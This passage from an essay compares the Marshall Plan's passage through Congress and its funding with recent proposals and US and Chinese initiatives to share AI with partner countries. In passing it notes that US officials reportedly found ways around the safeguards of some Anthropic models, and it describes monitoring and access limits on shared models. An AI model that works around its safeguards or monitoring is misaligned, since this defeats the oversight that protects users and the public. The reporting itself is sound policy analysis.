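Cabinet members toured the country giving speeches, but the law barred the State Department from running a propaganda campaign. A private group, the Committee for the Marshall Plan, could run one. Henry Stimson, a Republican who had been Secretary of War under Roosevelt, became its national chairman in late October. Its board included bankers, trade union leaders and Dean Acheson, who was then out of office and spoke for the plan in cities from Palo Alto to Duluth. The committee circulated petitions, paid for radio broadcasts and supplied 26 witnesses for the congressional hearings. It talked mostly about humanitarian need and American prosperity and said little about communism.

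The historian Michael Wala considers the committee's work crucial. The polls are not enough to establish whether he is right, because opposition had already fallen to 17% when the committee was about two months old, and the government had been campaigning too. The committee probably did more to organise support than to create it. By the time of the vote, members of Congress could point to endorsements from farmers, lawyers, teachers and the Daughters of the American Revolution.

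### Vandenberg's bargain

Vandenberg had once opposed American involvement abroad, which made him more persuasive to Republicans who still opposed it. He worked closely with Marshall on the bill and got changes that made it easier for those Republicans to accept.

The administration asked for $6.8 billion for the first 15 months. Vandenberg's committee reduced this to $5.3 billion for 12 months. Republicans could report a cut of $1.5 billion, but the monthly rate fell by less than 3%, from about $453 million to $442 million. The shorter period also meant Congress would vote again in a year.

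The administration's proposal would have given the State Department control of almost the whole programme, but Republicans distrusted the department. The committee instead gave the programme to a separate agency, the ECA, and removed the Secretary of State's veto. According to the Marshall Foundation, the president would settle any dispute between the Secretary and the ECA's Administrator. The committee also added a board of up to twelve private citizens to advise the Administrator, and limited how many could come from one party. Congressional leaders wanted a Republican businessman to run the agency, and Truman appointed one, Hoffman.

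Congress set up a joint "watchdog" committee to follow the spending. It also added rules on surplus crops and American ships, which gave farmers and seamen a reason to support the programme. The Congressional Research Service cites historians who say the administration also traded favours for votes.

Vandenberg's committee approved the bill unanimously on 13 February 1948, after more than a month of hearings and, according to Time's *The Congress Unbruised*, five days of private meetings. The communist coup in Prague came later that month, so it cannot explain the committee's support, but it helped Vandenberg when he opened the Senate debate on 1 March. His speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *The Battle for World Peace and Stability*, accused Moscow of waging a "pressure war against the independent recovery of western Europe".

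### Taft's amendment and the final votes

Taft was a more dangerous opponent than Kem because he was willing to vote for some aid. On 12 March he proposed cutting the first year's money from $5.3 billion to $4 billion. He argued that the plan had no economic justification. In 1947 the United States had exported $11.4 billion more in goods and services than it imported, and he blamed this for much of the inflation. He thought it would take a hundred years of improved trade to repay Americans for $17 billion of aid. But he was prepared to pay for some aid because he believed that better living standards would weaken communism in Europe.

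He did not think the events in Prague made the bill more urgent. In his view the Communists had only consolidated their position in a country where Russia was already dominant, and the plan could not have stopped them. He also criticised Truman and Marshall for using the fear of war to hurry the bill through.

The Senate rejected his cut that night. These were the main votes on the programme and its money:

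| Date | Chamber | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 1948 | Senate | Taft's cut to $4 billion | 31 | 56 |
| 13 March 1948 | Senate | Passing the bill | 69 | 17 |
| 31 March 1948 | House | Passing its own version | 329 | 74 |
| 2 April 1948 | House | The final text | 318 | 75 |
| 20 June 1948 | House | The first year's money | 319 | 62 |
| 12 April 1949 | House | Renewing the programme | 355 | 49 |

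The count on Taft's amendment comes from a summary of *The Charlotte News*, which also reports that 23 Republicans voted against him. The roll-call database Voteview records the Senate's vote on the bill itself, the House's first vote, and the House's vote on the final text. The two House votes are easy to confuse, and some histories give slightly different totals for them.

Taft would have needed thirteen senators to change sides to cut the sum. The shock of the Prague coup could have moved that many, so it may have saved the full amount, though some kind of aid bill would likely have passed without it. In the final Senate vote, 31 Republicans and 38 Democrats voted for the bill, and 13 Republicans and four Democrats voted against it, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Senate Passes Aid Bill for Europe*. Taft voted for it.

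The House version combined aid for Europe with money and arms for China in a $6.2 billion package, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Aid Bill*. Many Republicans thought Truman was neglecting China, and the final Act also included aid for it.

Congress was able to fund aid to Europe and still cut taxes. The federal government ran a surplus of nearly $12 billion in the year to June 1948. On 2 April 1948, the day it finished the aid bill, Congress overrode Truman's veto of a tax cut worth about $5 billion a year.

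### A new fight over the money each year

The Act did not provide most of the money. Congress usually votes twice on a programme like this, first to authorise a maximum and later to appropriate the funds. In June 1948 the House tried to make $4 billion last 15 months instead of 12, which would have cut monthly spending from about $333 million to $267 million. Vandenberg said a programme cut this deeply would be worse than none, and compared it to throwing a drowning man a rope that was too short. The compromise kept the 15 months but let the president spend the money in 12 if necessary (Papers Past, *Congress Virtually Removes Cuts in European Aid Plan*).

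The ECA did need the money sooner, and in 1949 Congress voted another $1,074 million to cover April to June, which largely undid the previous summer's cut. By then the Democrats controlled both houses, and the House had renewed the programme by an even larger majority than in 1948, according to Voteview.

The Congressional Research Service gives the following amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Period | Direct appropriations | Total available to the ECA for Europe |
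|---|---|---|
| April 1948 to June 1949 | 5,074.0 | 6,220.6 |
| July 1949 to June 1950 | 3,628.4 | 4,060.2 |
| July 1950 to June 1951 | 2,200.0 | 2,254.1 |

The totals also include authority to make loans and guarantees, and transfers to and from other agencies. Aid was supposed to fall as Europe recovered, so a smaller appropriation did not necessarily mean Congress had broken a promise. But Congress made some extra cuts. For 1950–51 it voted $2,250 million for the programme and took back $50 million in another section of the same law.

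Congress controlled small sums as well. It limited the ECA's administrative and other expenses to $58 million in an appropriation act (reproduced in Marshall Foundation, 2014). No more than $6 million of that could go to technical assistance, the part of the programme that sent European managers to American factories.

### From recovery to rearmament

Congress began paying for European weapons before the Korean War. In October 1949, six months after the United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty, Congress approved about $1.3 billion of military aid, mostly for the new allies. Economic aid to Europe was still much larger.

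North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and within about a year military aid exceeded economic aid. In the Mutual Security Act of October 1951, Congress authorised about $5 billion of military aid for Europe and about $1 billion of economic aid. The new Mutual Security Agency handled the economic aid with defence in mind.

Money had already begun to move between programmes. By June 1951 the ECA had received about $255 million from military aid funds. In the year to that June it also gave up $225 million to help India, Yugoslavia and the Far East, which was about a tenth of the new money Congress had voted for European recovery. Congress had ordered the transfer to Yugoslavia, and the president ordered the others.

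### Why did the promise seem believable?

No European government had a legal right to the second year's aid. The Act also barred aid that would seriously harm the American economy. When another senator mentioned the full cost during the March debate, Taft replied, "There will be no $17,000,000,000, so far as I am concerned." He denied that the first year's vote created even a moral commitment to a second year of aid.

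The risk that Congress would stop the aid mattered most for projects that took several years. Suppose France wants a steel mill that will take three years to build and needs $10 million of American machinery each year. France will also spend francs worth $20 million a year on labour and materials. If Congress stops the aid after one year, France will have spent $20 million on a third of a mill that makes no steel. A government that expects this will ask for wheat or spare parts instead, because they are useful as soon as they arrive.

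European governments were willing to take the risk, and put up about three-quarters of the cost of the large projects that the ECA helped finance. Some of that was counterpart money, and governments would have started some of the projects anyway. But they would have been less likely to choose large projects that needed American equipment if they had expected the aid to stop.

Europeans had good reasons to expect more aid. About 70% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats who voted in the Senate had supported the plan, so it was likely to survive a Republican victory in the 1948 presidential election. Europeans could also see that Congress was paying because of communism. Taft voted for the plan for that reason, even though he rejected every economic argument for it. That motive grew stronger from 1948 on, with the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, the first Soviet atomic test and the war in Korea.

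Marshall doubted that goodwill alone would make promises last. In his foreword to Theodore Wilson's *The Marshall Plan* (1977), Henry Cabot Lodge, who sat on Vandenberg's committee, recalls Marshall telling him at the hearings that people make promises "until they get clear of a dilemma; and then they revert". The United States still faced its dilemma when the programme ended. Fear of the Soviet Union kept Congress sending money to Europe, but it also changed what the money was for. In 1952, a government that had planned on American machinery for its factories was more likely to get weapons.

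## Who has proposed a Marshall Plan for AI?

Since 2024, several American writers, think tanks and companies have argued that competition with China gives the United States a reason to build partnerships around its AI, much as fear of the Soviet Union kept Congress paying for European aid. Few mention the Marshall Plan. Some cite the nuclear diplomacy of the 1950s as a precedent instead, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, cites dams and highways. They also disagree about what partners should receive and whether China could ever join.

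### The Axios column

Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen (2025) headed a column "An AI Marshall Plan" in *Axios AM*, a newsletter from the American news site Axios. They had talked to scores of executives and officials, many of whom were mystified that President Trump had alienated allies such as Canada and Europe. Instead, VandeHei and Allen wanted an American-led "super-alliance" against China that would include Canada, Europe, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, much of the Middle East, and parts of Africa and South America.

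The members would "play by America's AI rules" and supply materials such as rare earths, which American industry needs. VandeHei and Allen do not say what the members would receive. Marshall also named no sum in his Harvard speech, but he offered help and asked the Europeans what they needed.

The words "Marshall Plan" appear in a separate proposal by VandeHei and Allen, which is mostly about the United States. They wanted a national effort to provide the chips, energy and infrastructure that AI requires, and to prepare workers for it through schools and state training programmes. They quote a colleague who called for a mixture of the Marshall Plan, the New Deal and the GI Bill, including "international aid efforts", which is the only mention of aid to other countries. As in many earlier calls for a new Marshall Plan, the name mainly means a large effort.

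OODA Loop's *Behind the Curtain*, a brief on a technology and security site, sums the column up as a case for America to "shed its inhibitions of sharing AI tech". The brief's editors added the idea of sharing to the alliance that VandeHei and Allen had proposed.

### What a leading country could share

Michel Justen makes the comparison properly. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, he cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent for "strategic benefit-sharing", in which the United States would give other countries gains from AI in exchange for agreements about who builds the most advanced systems and how governments control them. He also supports sharing for the sake of equality or welfare, but treats it as a separate subject. His list of possible benefits is long:

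| Kind of benefit | Some of Justen's examples |
|---|---|
| Money and resources | Cash for governments or citizens, energy, electricity grids, disaster insurance, new medical treatments, access to AI investment funds |
| AI itself | Monitored use of advanced models, computing power, data, expertise |
| A say in decisions | Adding tests that American models must pass, joining safety research or ethics commissions, regular briefings |
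| Security | Protection in a war, help against terrorism, defences against missiles or biological weapons |
| Promises of restraint | Not engaging in certain surveillance or trade practices |

In 2025 researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, sorted the options more simply. A country could share the inputs to AI (such as chips), access to finished systems, or the money AI earns. They treated stronger partnerships as one of several motives, alongside economic development and countries' wish to control their own technology.

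Access to AI is the least familiar of these benefits, and Justen describes many ways to limit it. To help Portugal run its hospitals, for example, the United States could offer a general model or a narrow medical one, which is easier to check for dangerous abilities. It could offer the newest version or one up to three generations older. If the United States kept the newest models off the market, an older one might still be better than anything Portugal could buy.

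American engineers could train the model to refuse dangerous questions and add a filter that checks each answer before a doctor sees it. They could monitor its use as it happens or inspect the records now and then, and they could slow it down or limit how many copies run at once. With hosted access, they could cut the hospitals off at any time. Handing over the parameters would remove most of this control, and Justen would call such a transfer power-sharing rather than benefit-sharing.

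The American government does not own most of what is on the list. Justen admits that AI companies may keep most of the gains, which would leave Washington with higher tax revenue and little else to bargain with. This is less of an obstacle than he suggests, because a government could buy computing time or model access for its partners, just as the ECA bought its wheat from private sellers. But Congress would have to vote for the money, and companies would have to agree to any limits Washington wanted to put on the use of what it bought.

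### What it would ask for in return

Justen proposes two uses for these benefits, one of which is to bring countries into a coalition on safe AI development. For example, an ally might get monitored use of an unreleased model and in return take steps at home to stop AI weapons from spreading.

The other is to protect the American lead. Justen hopes that developers who are well ahead will be able to slow down and test their systems. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, might receive money and more military protection in return for securing the chip supply and tightening its export controls. China might receive AI tools useful only for defence if it stopped certain dangerous work and did not steal American models. Justen thinks Washington might also have to share power to get China to give up its most advanced AI development altogether.

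Justen credits the Marshall Plan with strengthening American alliances, creating markets for American goods and steadying a region that might have produced another war. The alliances owed at least as much to fear of the Soviet Union. His comparison is also weak on what he wants in return, because the conditions in the 1948 agreements concerned budgets, trade and raw materials. The American limits on trade with the Soviet bloc came closest to his demands, and Western European governments kept trying to loosen them.

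The precedent is therefore more encouraging for some of his deals than for others. Marshall aid helped when it paid for something governments already partly wanted, such as the European Payments Union. An ally already worried about AI weapons might well accept help controlling them. But a government that sees its own AI programme as vital is more like the Dutch government, which attacked in Indonesia despite an apparent threat to its aid.

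Justen also acknowledges that generous offers can backfire. If Washington pays countries to slow their AI programmes, some may speed them up first to have more to sell. Countries that receive less than their neighbours may resent it.

### The nuclear precedent

Two better-known proposals draw on a different episode in American history. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear energy while reducing the danger of nuclear war. The speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

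*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts this bargain to AI. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher who used to work at OpenAI, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies found a group whose members commit to holding their own frontier developers to common safety standards, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and keeping high-risk AI away from countries outside the group.

The benefits compensate countries for making the other two commitments. A country with no large AI company might hope to attract one with lax rules. It would give up that chance by joining, but in return it could ask for subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and countries in the Global South would be the main recipients.

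O'Keefe thinks the group could enforce its rules because the United States and its allies contributed over 90% of the value of the chip supply chain when he wrote. Experts from a central body would inspect members, as the IAEA does, and members would also assess one another. A government that broke the rules could lose its access to advanced chips and models. O'Keefe suggests a new version of CoCom, the Cold War committee on strategic exports, for the controls on outsiders.

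O'Keefe warns that a member might collect chips and models, then leave and use them as it liked. A Marshall Plan recipient that broke its agreement could also have kept its new power station, but that would not have threatened the United States. Nuclear aid carried more risk. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Justen likewise warns that Atoms for Peace may have helped nuclear weapons spread. O'Keefe wants benefits that are valuable to loyal members but of little use to one that defects, and he leaves their design as an open problem.

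Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more openly political proposal in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy", named after a diplomatic term for an understanding between states, a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build AI quickly and deny its adversaries chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer AI's benefits to "a wider and wider group of countries" that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. Amodei likens this offer to Atoms for Peace.

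Amodei does not say exactly what a supporter would receive, but elsewhere in the essay he describes cures for diseases, better crops and help with running an economy. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year. De Long and Eichengreen estimate that Marshall Plan money added about half a percentage point to growth. Even a small part of what Amodei hopes for could matter far more to an economy than Marshall aid did. He acknowledges that a government would still have to find these advances useful and decide to adopt them.

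Amodei's coalition would also explicitly ask its partners for political support, whereas the aid agreements of 1948 left foreign policy out. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he again urged democracies to share supply chains and keep adversaries out, according to The Decoder, a German AI news site.

The choice of precedent affects how long the arrangement would last. Marshall aid was due to end in 1952, but a bargain like O'Keefe's would need inspections and benefits for as long as advanced AI remained dangerous.

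### Partnerships and investments

OpenAI's proposals are less like foreign aid. In its November 2024 blueprint for AI infrastructure, OpenAI (2024) called for a "North American Compact for AI" to make it easier for countries in the Western Hemisphere to share capital, supply chains and skilled workers. The group could grow to include allies elsewhere, such as the United Arab Emirates, until it was large enough to compete with China's alliances. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global policy, presented the blueprint the same day at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. According to the transcript in CSIS's *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI* (2024), he described the compact as a counter to an "autocratic bloc" that China was organising.

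The blueprint's historical examples are all American: the car industry, the Tennessee Valley Authority's dams, the Manhattan Project and the interstate highways. This suits its purpose, because much of the money would flow into the United States, whereas Marshall aid flowed out. OpenAI counted $175 billion in funds worldwide awaiting investment in infrastructure. Lehane told his audience that bringing this money to the United States would help reindustrialise the country.

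OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) offers more to foreign governments. Through a programme called OpenAI for Countries, the company would help them build data centres in their own countries and would provide a version of ChatGPT adapted for their citizens. OpenAI promised to coordinate these partnerships with the American government. In his introduction, Lehane recalls how the United States and Europe spread democratic values while building "the financial rails for the world" together, but he does not mention the Marshall Plan.

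The same paper proposes sharing profits with Americans, but OpenAI offers foreign governments no such share. Communities that host the company's data centres could receive part of the financial gains through local trusts, partly modelled on Alaska's fund for distributing oil money.

Think tanks have also suggested using American technology to attract partners. In May 2025, as the Trump administration was replacing an export rule that sorted countries into tiers, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". These countries want to buy the chips and could lean towards either Washington or Beijing.

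That July the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) advised Washington to support useful AI applications abroad so that other countries would feel less need for their own frontier computing power. It also wanted Washington to keep building secure data centres with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States. The ECA, by contrast, often tried to help countries make goods for themselves, as when it helped Scotland to make alcohol that Britain had been importing.

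Under some proposals, the partner would pay too. In 2026 Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, described a draft plan for the United States and Israel to each put about $500 million a year into joint work on AI, chips, energy and other technology, which together would come to $10 billion over ten years. Israeli firms would get easier access to American government contracts, and the United States would get data and the results of trials in Israel. About fifty experts from the two countries wrote the draft, and neither government had signed it.

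In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought suggested joint ownership of an international project to build very advanced AI, modelled on Intelsat, a satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Members invested in Intelsat and voted in proportion to their shares, which at first gave the United States a majority. Americans could lead a similar AI project while allies held a stake that did not depend on a yearly vote in Congress.

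### How close are they to the original?

The Marshall Plan combined large gifts with a body of recipients that helped to divide them, and its authors at least invited the rival. The main AI proposals keep different parts of this:

| Proposal | Precedent | Gift or sale? | Who divides the benefits? | Is the rival invited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Plan | None | About nine-tenths gifts | The ECA, advised by the recipients in the OEEC | Yes, on terms it was likely to refuse |
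| VandeHei and Allen | Marshall Plan | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Justen | Marshall Plan | Gifts in exchange for commitments on AI | The United States | Yes, through separate deals |
| O'Keefe | Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and CoCom | Gifts and subsidies from the members that gain most | Recipients help to design the programme | Left open |
| Amodei | Atoms for Peace | Benefits in exchange for political support | Not stated | Yes, if it stops competing |
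| OpenAI | American public works and industry | Partnerships and investment | No joint body | No |

Nearly all of these proposals lack an equivalent of the OEEC. O'Keefe's comes closest, since he wants recipients "in the driver's seat" when the group decides what benefits to offer. But recipients would choose from a menu according to their own needs, while OEEC members had to divide a limited sum among themselves, which spared Washington some of the blame for who got what. If the United States made a separate AI deal with each partner, it would have to answer every complaint itself.

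The broad proposals also lack a figure like the $19 billion that the Europeans requested in 1947. VandeHei and Allen, Justen, O'Keefe and Amodei don't estimate what partners need from AI or what it would cost to supply. Without such an estimate, their plans are hard to compare in size with the Marshall Plan and would be hard to put to Congress.

They differ most over how to treat the rival. Marshall made his offer to Moscow at the start, before Western Europe had organised itself. Amodei would build the coalition first and isolate its adversaries until they were "better off taking the same bargain". He also hopes that democracies can use AI to get information past the censors in autocratic countries. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article in the *Journal of Political Risk*, connects the two ideas, with the benefits first persuading autocracies to stop competing and the same technology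 then helping to democratise them. The Chinese government could make that connection too, and it would have much the same reason to refuse as Stalin had. O'Keefe leaves China's membership open because a group without China would lose much of its power to enforce the rules if China learned to make its own advanced chips.

### Objections and a plan without a donor

Amodei's critics mostly object to the race with China and care little about the historical comparison. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argues that the entente strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or political preferences. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control AI more capable than humans, so the coalition could win the race and still lose control of the AI it built. If he is right, sharing the benefits would not fix the strategy. His objection is weaker against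 O'Keefe's proposal, which makes safety rules a condition of membership.

The left-wing magazine Current Affairs attacks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and distrusts the American government that would lead the coalition. Many European voters had similar doubts about the United States in 1948, but their governments took the aid, partly because they feared the Soviet Union more. Fewer governments may feel that way about China, especially distant ones.

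In its 2026 issue brief *Allies and partners*, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, still called for cross-border coalitions and shared public institutions for AI, though it acknowledged that trust in the old alliances was wearing away. Axios reported the same year that the Trump administration's restrictions on access to AI were part of a "transactional approach to alliances".

Some likely recipients would rather not rely on an American offer. In early 2026 the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* set out two ways for middle powers, such as the EU's members, India and Japan, to get frontier AI. One was to form a special relationship with the United States or China, at the risk that the stronger partner would use their dependence against them. According to the paper, the United States had used its technological dominance to press even Britain for trade and regulatory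 concessions.

The other way was to build their own AI. Few of them could afford to catch up alone, since the United States and China had around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. The think tank therefore proposed that they form a club to pool the costs and take chances on research the leaders were neglecting, for example in robotics. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise holds that middle powers can keep a real choice of technology by working together, though none can match the two leaders alone.

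Such a club would include some of the OEEC's members but would lack the American money the OEEC had. It could also make an American offer more likely to work. Middle powers with a joint AI programme could bargain with Washington much as Britain and France did over the customs union, because they would have an alternative if they rejected its terms.

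## Has the American AI offer won partners or hardened blocs?

While think tanks and companies were drafting these proposals, the Trump administration began making its own offer. It wants other countries to buy American AI, and it has brought about 25 of them into a supply-chain coalition. In 2026 it also told them to stay out of a rival Chinese organisation. Only one coalition member is known to have joined that organisation, but several countries that Washington wants as partners deal openly with both sides.

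### Packages for sale

The offer began with the AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to MeriTalk, an American site on government technology, the plan called for the Commerce and State departments to help industry supply allies with "secure, full-stack AI export packages". A full stack has five layers: chips and servers, data systems, models, security and finished applications. Trump signed an executive order on these exports the same month, and the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program in October.

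Companies apply as a consortium led by an American firm. Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains that a package must cover all five layers and exclude Chinese companies and nearly all Chinese technology. Firms from other countries can take part. The hardware normally qualifies if at least 51% of its value is American, much as Congress in 1948 reserved half of the aid cargo for American ships. Applicants must also name a target market and their foreign competitors there. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* adds that they have a stronger case where American involvement could sway a buyer's choice between American and Chinese technology.

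Commerce received 78 applications and named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now prefers the term "super intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American commercial diplomats will show foreign buyers a menu of the packages. The chosen companies get introductions to foreign governments, faster reviews of their export licences and priority for federal financing, but The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* notes that they do not get a contract.

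Suppose a health ministry in a poor country picks a $100 million AI package that reads X-rays. American diplomats introduce the ministry to the sellers, and the Commerce Department prioritises the export licence for the chips. The ministry still has to raise the $100 million, perhaps by borrowing it from an American agency and repaying it with interest. Under the Marshall Plan, the ECA would have paid the American companies itself.

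### Loans, volunteers and licences

The administration added some help with costs at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, told the delegates that American companies could build AI infrastructure for them: "They build it; it's yours." The new measures come from Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, and from the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026):

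| Part of the offer | Sold, lent or given? | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack packages | Sold | Companies sell them, and American officials promote them |
| National Champions Initiative | Sold | Packages include the partner country's own leading AI companies |
| Export-Import Bank and International Development Finance Corporation | Mostly lent | New AI programmes to help developing countries pay for American technology |
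| Trade and Development Agency and Millennium Challenge Corporation | Mostly given | New AI programmes at two agencies that normally make grants |
| World Bank fund | Terms not stated | A fund started by the US Treasury to help countries adopt AI |
| Tech Prosperity Corps | Given | Peace Corps volunteers help partners use AI in public services |

Neither document gives a total for the loans or grants. The National Champions Initiative responds to a reasonable fear that buying American AI would put local developers out of business. (In November the press also used "national champions" for a planned list of American companies, including Nvidia and OpenAI.)

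Unlike Marshall aid, this offer is mostly sales. That would matter less if Washington were enabling sales that would not otherwise happen. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The programme listed its first packages only in November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether its deals would have happened without it.

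Even rich buyers who do not need American money need American permission to buy the best chips. On 23 November the Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports to Qatar of up to 300,000 advanced chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), a third can go to Qatar's national AI company, and the rest are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal limits physical and remote access to the chips and requires checks on customers, and the department will monitor compliance.

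The department also presented the deal as a follow-up to a 2025 economic partnership that includes Qatari investment in the United States. Qatar therefore sends money to the United States, both to buy chips and to invest. It needs licences rather than dollars, and Washington can withhold a licence as the ECA could withhold a shipment.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. Its members include Japan, South Korea and Australia. The declaration they sign is not binding, but Washington wants it to lead to joint projects and export controls. In return, members can take part in shared AI investments, according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*.

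The OEEC's members sought American help because they lacked dollars, whereas some Pax Silica members have things that American companies lack, such as critical minerals. The closest Marshall Plan equivalent to these contributions is the clause in which France promised to help the United States obtain raw materials.

At a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, ten more countries joined. A wider group of 35 governments signed a statement on "AI opportunity" covering research, computing infrastructure, energy and minerals, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The 1948 agreements also covered domestic policy, but they were formal and backed by aid.

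The British defence institute RUSI counts 25 signatories to Pax Silica, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean reports complaints that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States, and inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still thinks it is the best group available for the purpose.

### Cutting off foreign users

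Two weeks before the June summit, the American government showed how easily it could cut off foreign access to American AI. On 12 June Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to suspend access to its newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company responded by switching both models off for everyone, though older models stayed available.

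The US issued the order over security concerns after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. Anthropic said the problem was narrow and that it had not received a detailed written explanation. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

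The US order made no exception for allies. While it lasted, a Japanese engineer had no more right to use Fable 5 than a Russian one. A British company that had built the model into its products could have lost part of its service overnight, even though no one in Britain had done anything wrong. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the order a reversal of policy. In February, Kratsios had promised partners AI under their own control.

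European governments did not turn away from Washington after the order, and Italy joined Pax Silica the next month. But the order strengthened the case European think tanks had already made for Europe to pool resources and build its own AI. France is the furthest along. Its leading AI company, Mistral, released a model in October that performs better than some advanced Chinese models, according to Business Standard.

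Most European countries have no such company. In the same article, Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment say that access for countries like Britain and Germany "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". Such countries may need to stay close to the United States for chips and data centres even if they trust it less.

### What China offers instead

On 16 July 2026, 29 governments, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Beijing says the organization's purpose is international cooperation and global governance of AI. Kratsios had told the Delhi summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Governments that want to help write common rules therefore have a reason to join WAICO that has little to do with Chinese technology.

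China's main technical attraction is its open-weight models, which cost less than the leading American systems. Once a hospital in Kenya has downloaded one, Beijing cannot switch it off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. But Beijing can still block the release of new ones. In August, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models.

China also offers finance. AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary, has found Chinese government grants and loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana and Bangladesh are among the largest recipients. The count includes projects that "enable" AI as well as those that use it, so it could cover much ordinary digital infrastructure. It also measures how widely China has spread its money, and a country could receive a small loan without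 aligning more closely with China.

China and the United States are competing for somewhat different countries. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Business Standard that Beijing has to court third countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has a strong network of allies. This helps explain why China advertises WAICO as open to all and the United States insists on loyalty.

### The letter to 35 governments

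In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 governments that signed the June statement to "choose deliberately". The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that Pax Silica members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not name China. An American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

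The draft had no date. In a report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, Reuters said it could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether officials would change it first. It remains unclear whether the letter went out, but the department soon made the policy public, telling reporters in October that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that advanced a competing vision.

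That wording leaves both sides some room for interpretation. A WAICO member that attended few meetings might argue that it was not engaging substantively, but Washington could also apply the phrase to a country that worked closely with WAICO without joining it.

The demand is unlike anything in the 1948 aid agreements. Washington restricted what recipients could sell to the Soviet bloc, but Sweden could take Marshall aid while its large trade credit to Moscow was still running. The demand is closer to Stalin's order in July 1947 that Czechoslovakia not attend the Paris conference even for a day, though Stalin had far stronger means of enforcement. A country that ignores the State Department risks its place in a non-binding coalition, and perhaps some of the licences and investment that come with American goodwill.

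### Kazakhstan in both camps

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It gets about half its export income from oil and wants AI to become an export industry too. It also borders both China and Russia, so it can hardly ignore its neighbours' organisation.

The United States supplies Kazakhstan's most important AI technology. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reports that both of the country's national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips. The first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Firebird, an American developer, is building a group of data centres with the government at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city with large power stations. The plan is to spend $10 billion and install 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Google has agreed to open a cloud site in the capital. Kazakhstan's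 two main language models are adapted from Meta's open-weight models.

RUSI finds that China also supplies Kazakhstan with parts of several layers of the technology. Local officials say Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025, though that figure covers the whole economy. Kazakhstan hopes WAICO will give it a say in regional and global standards. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference in July that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI.

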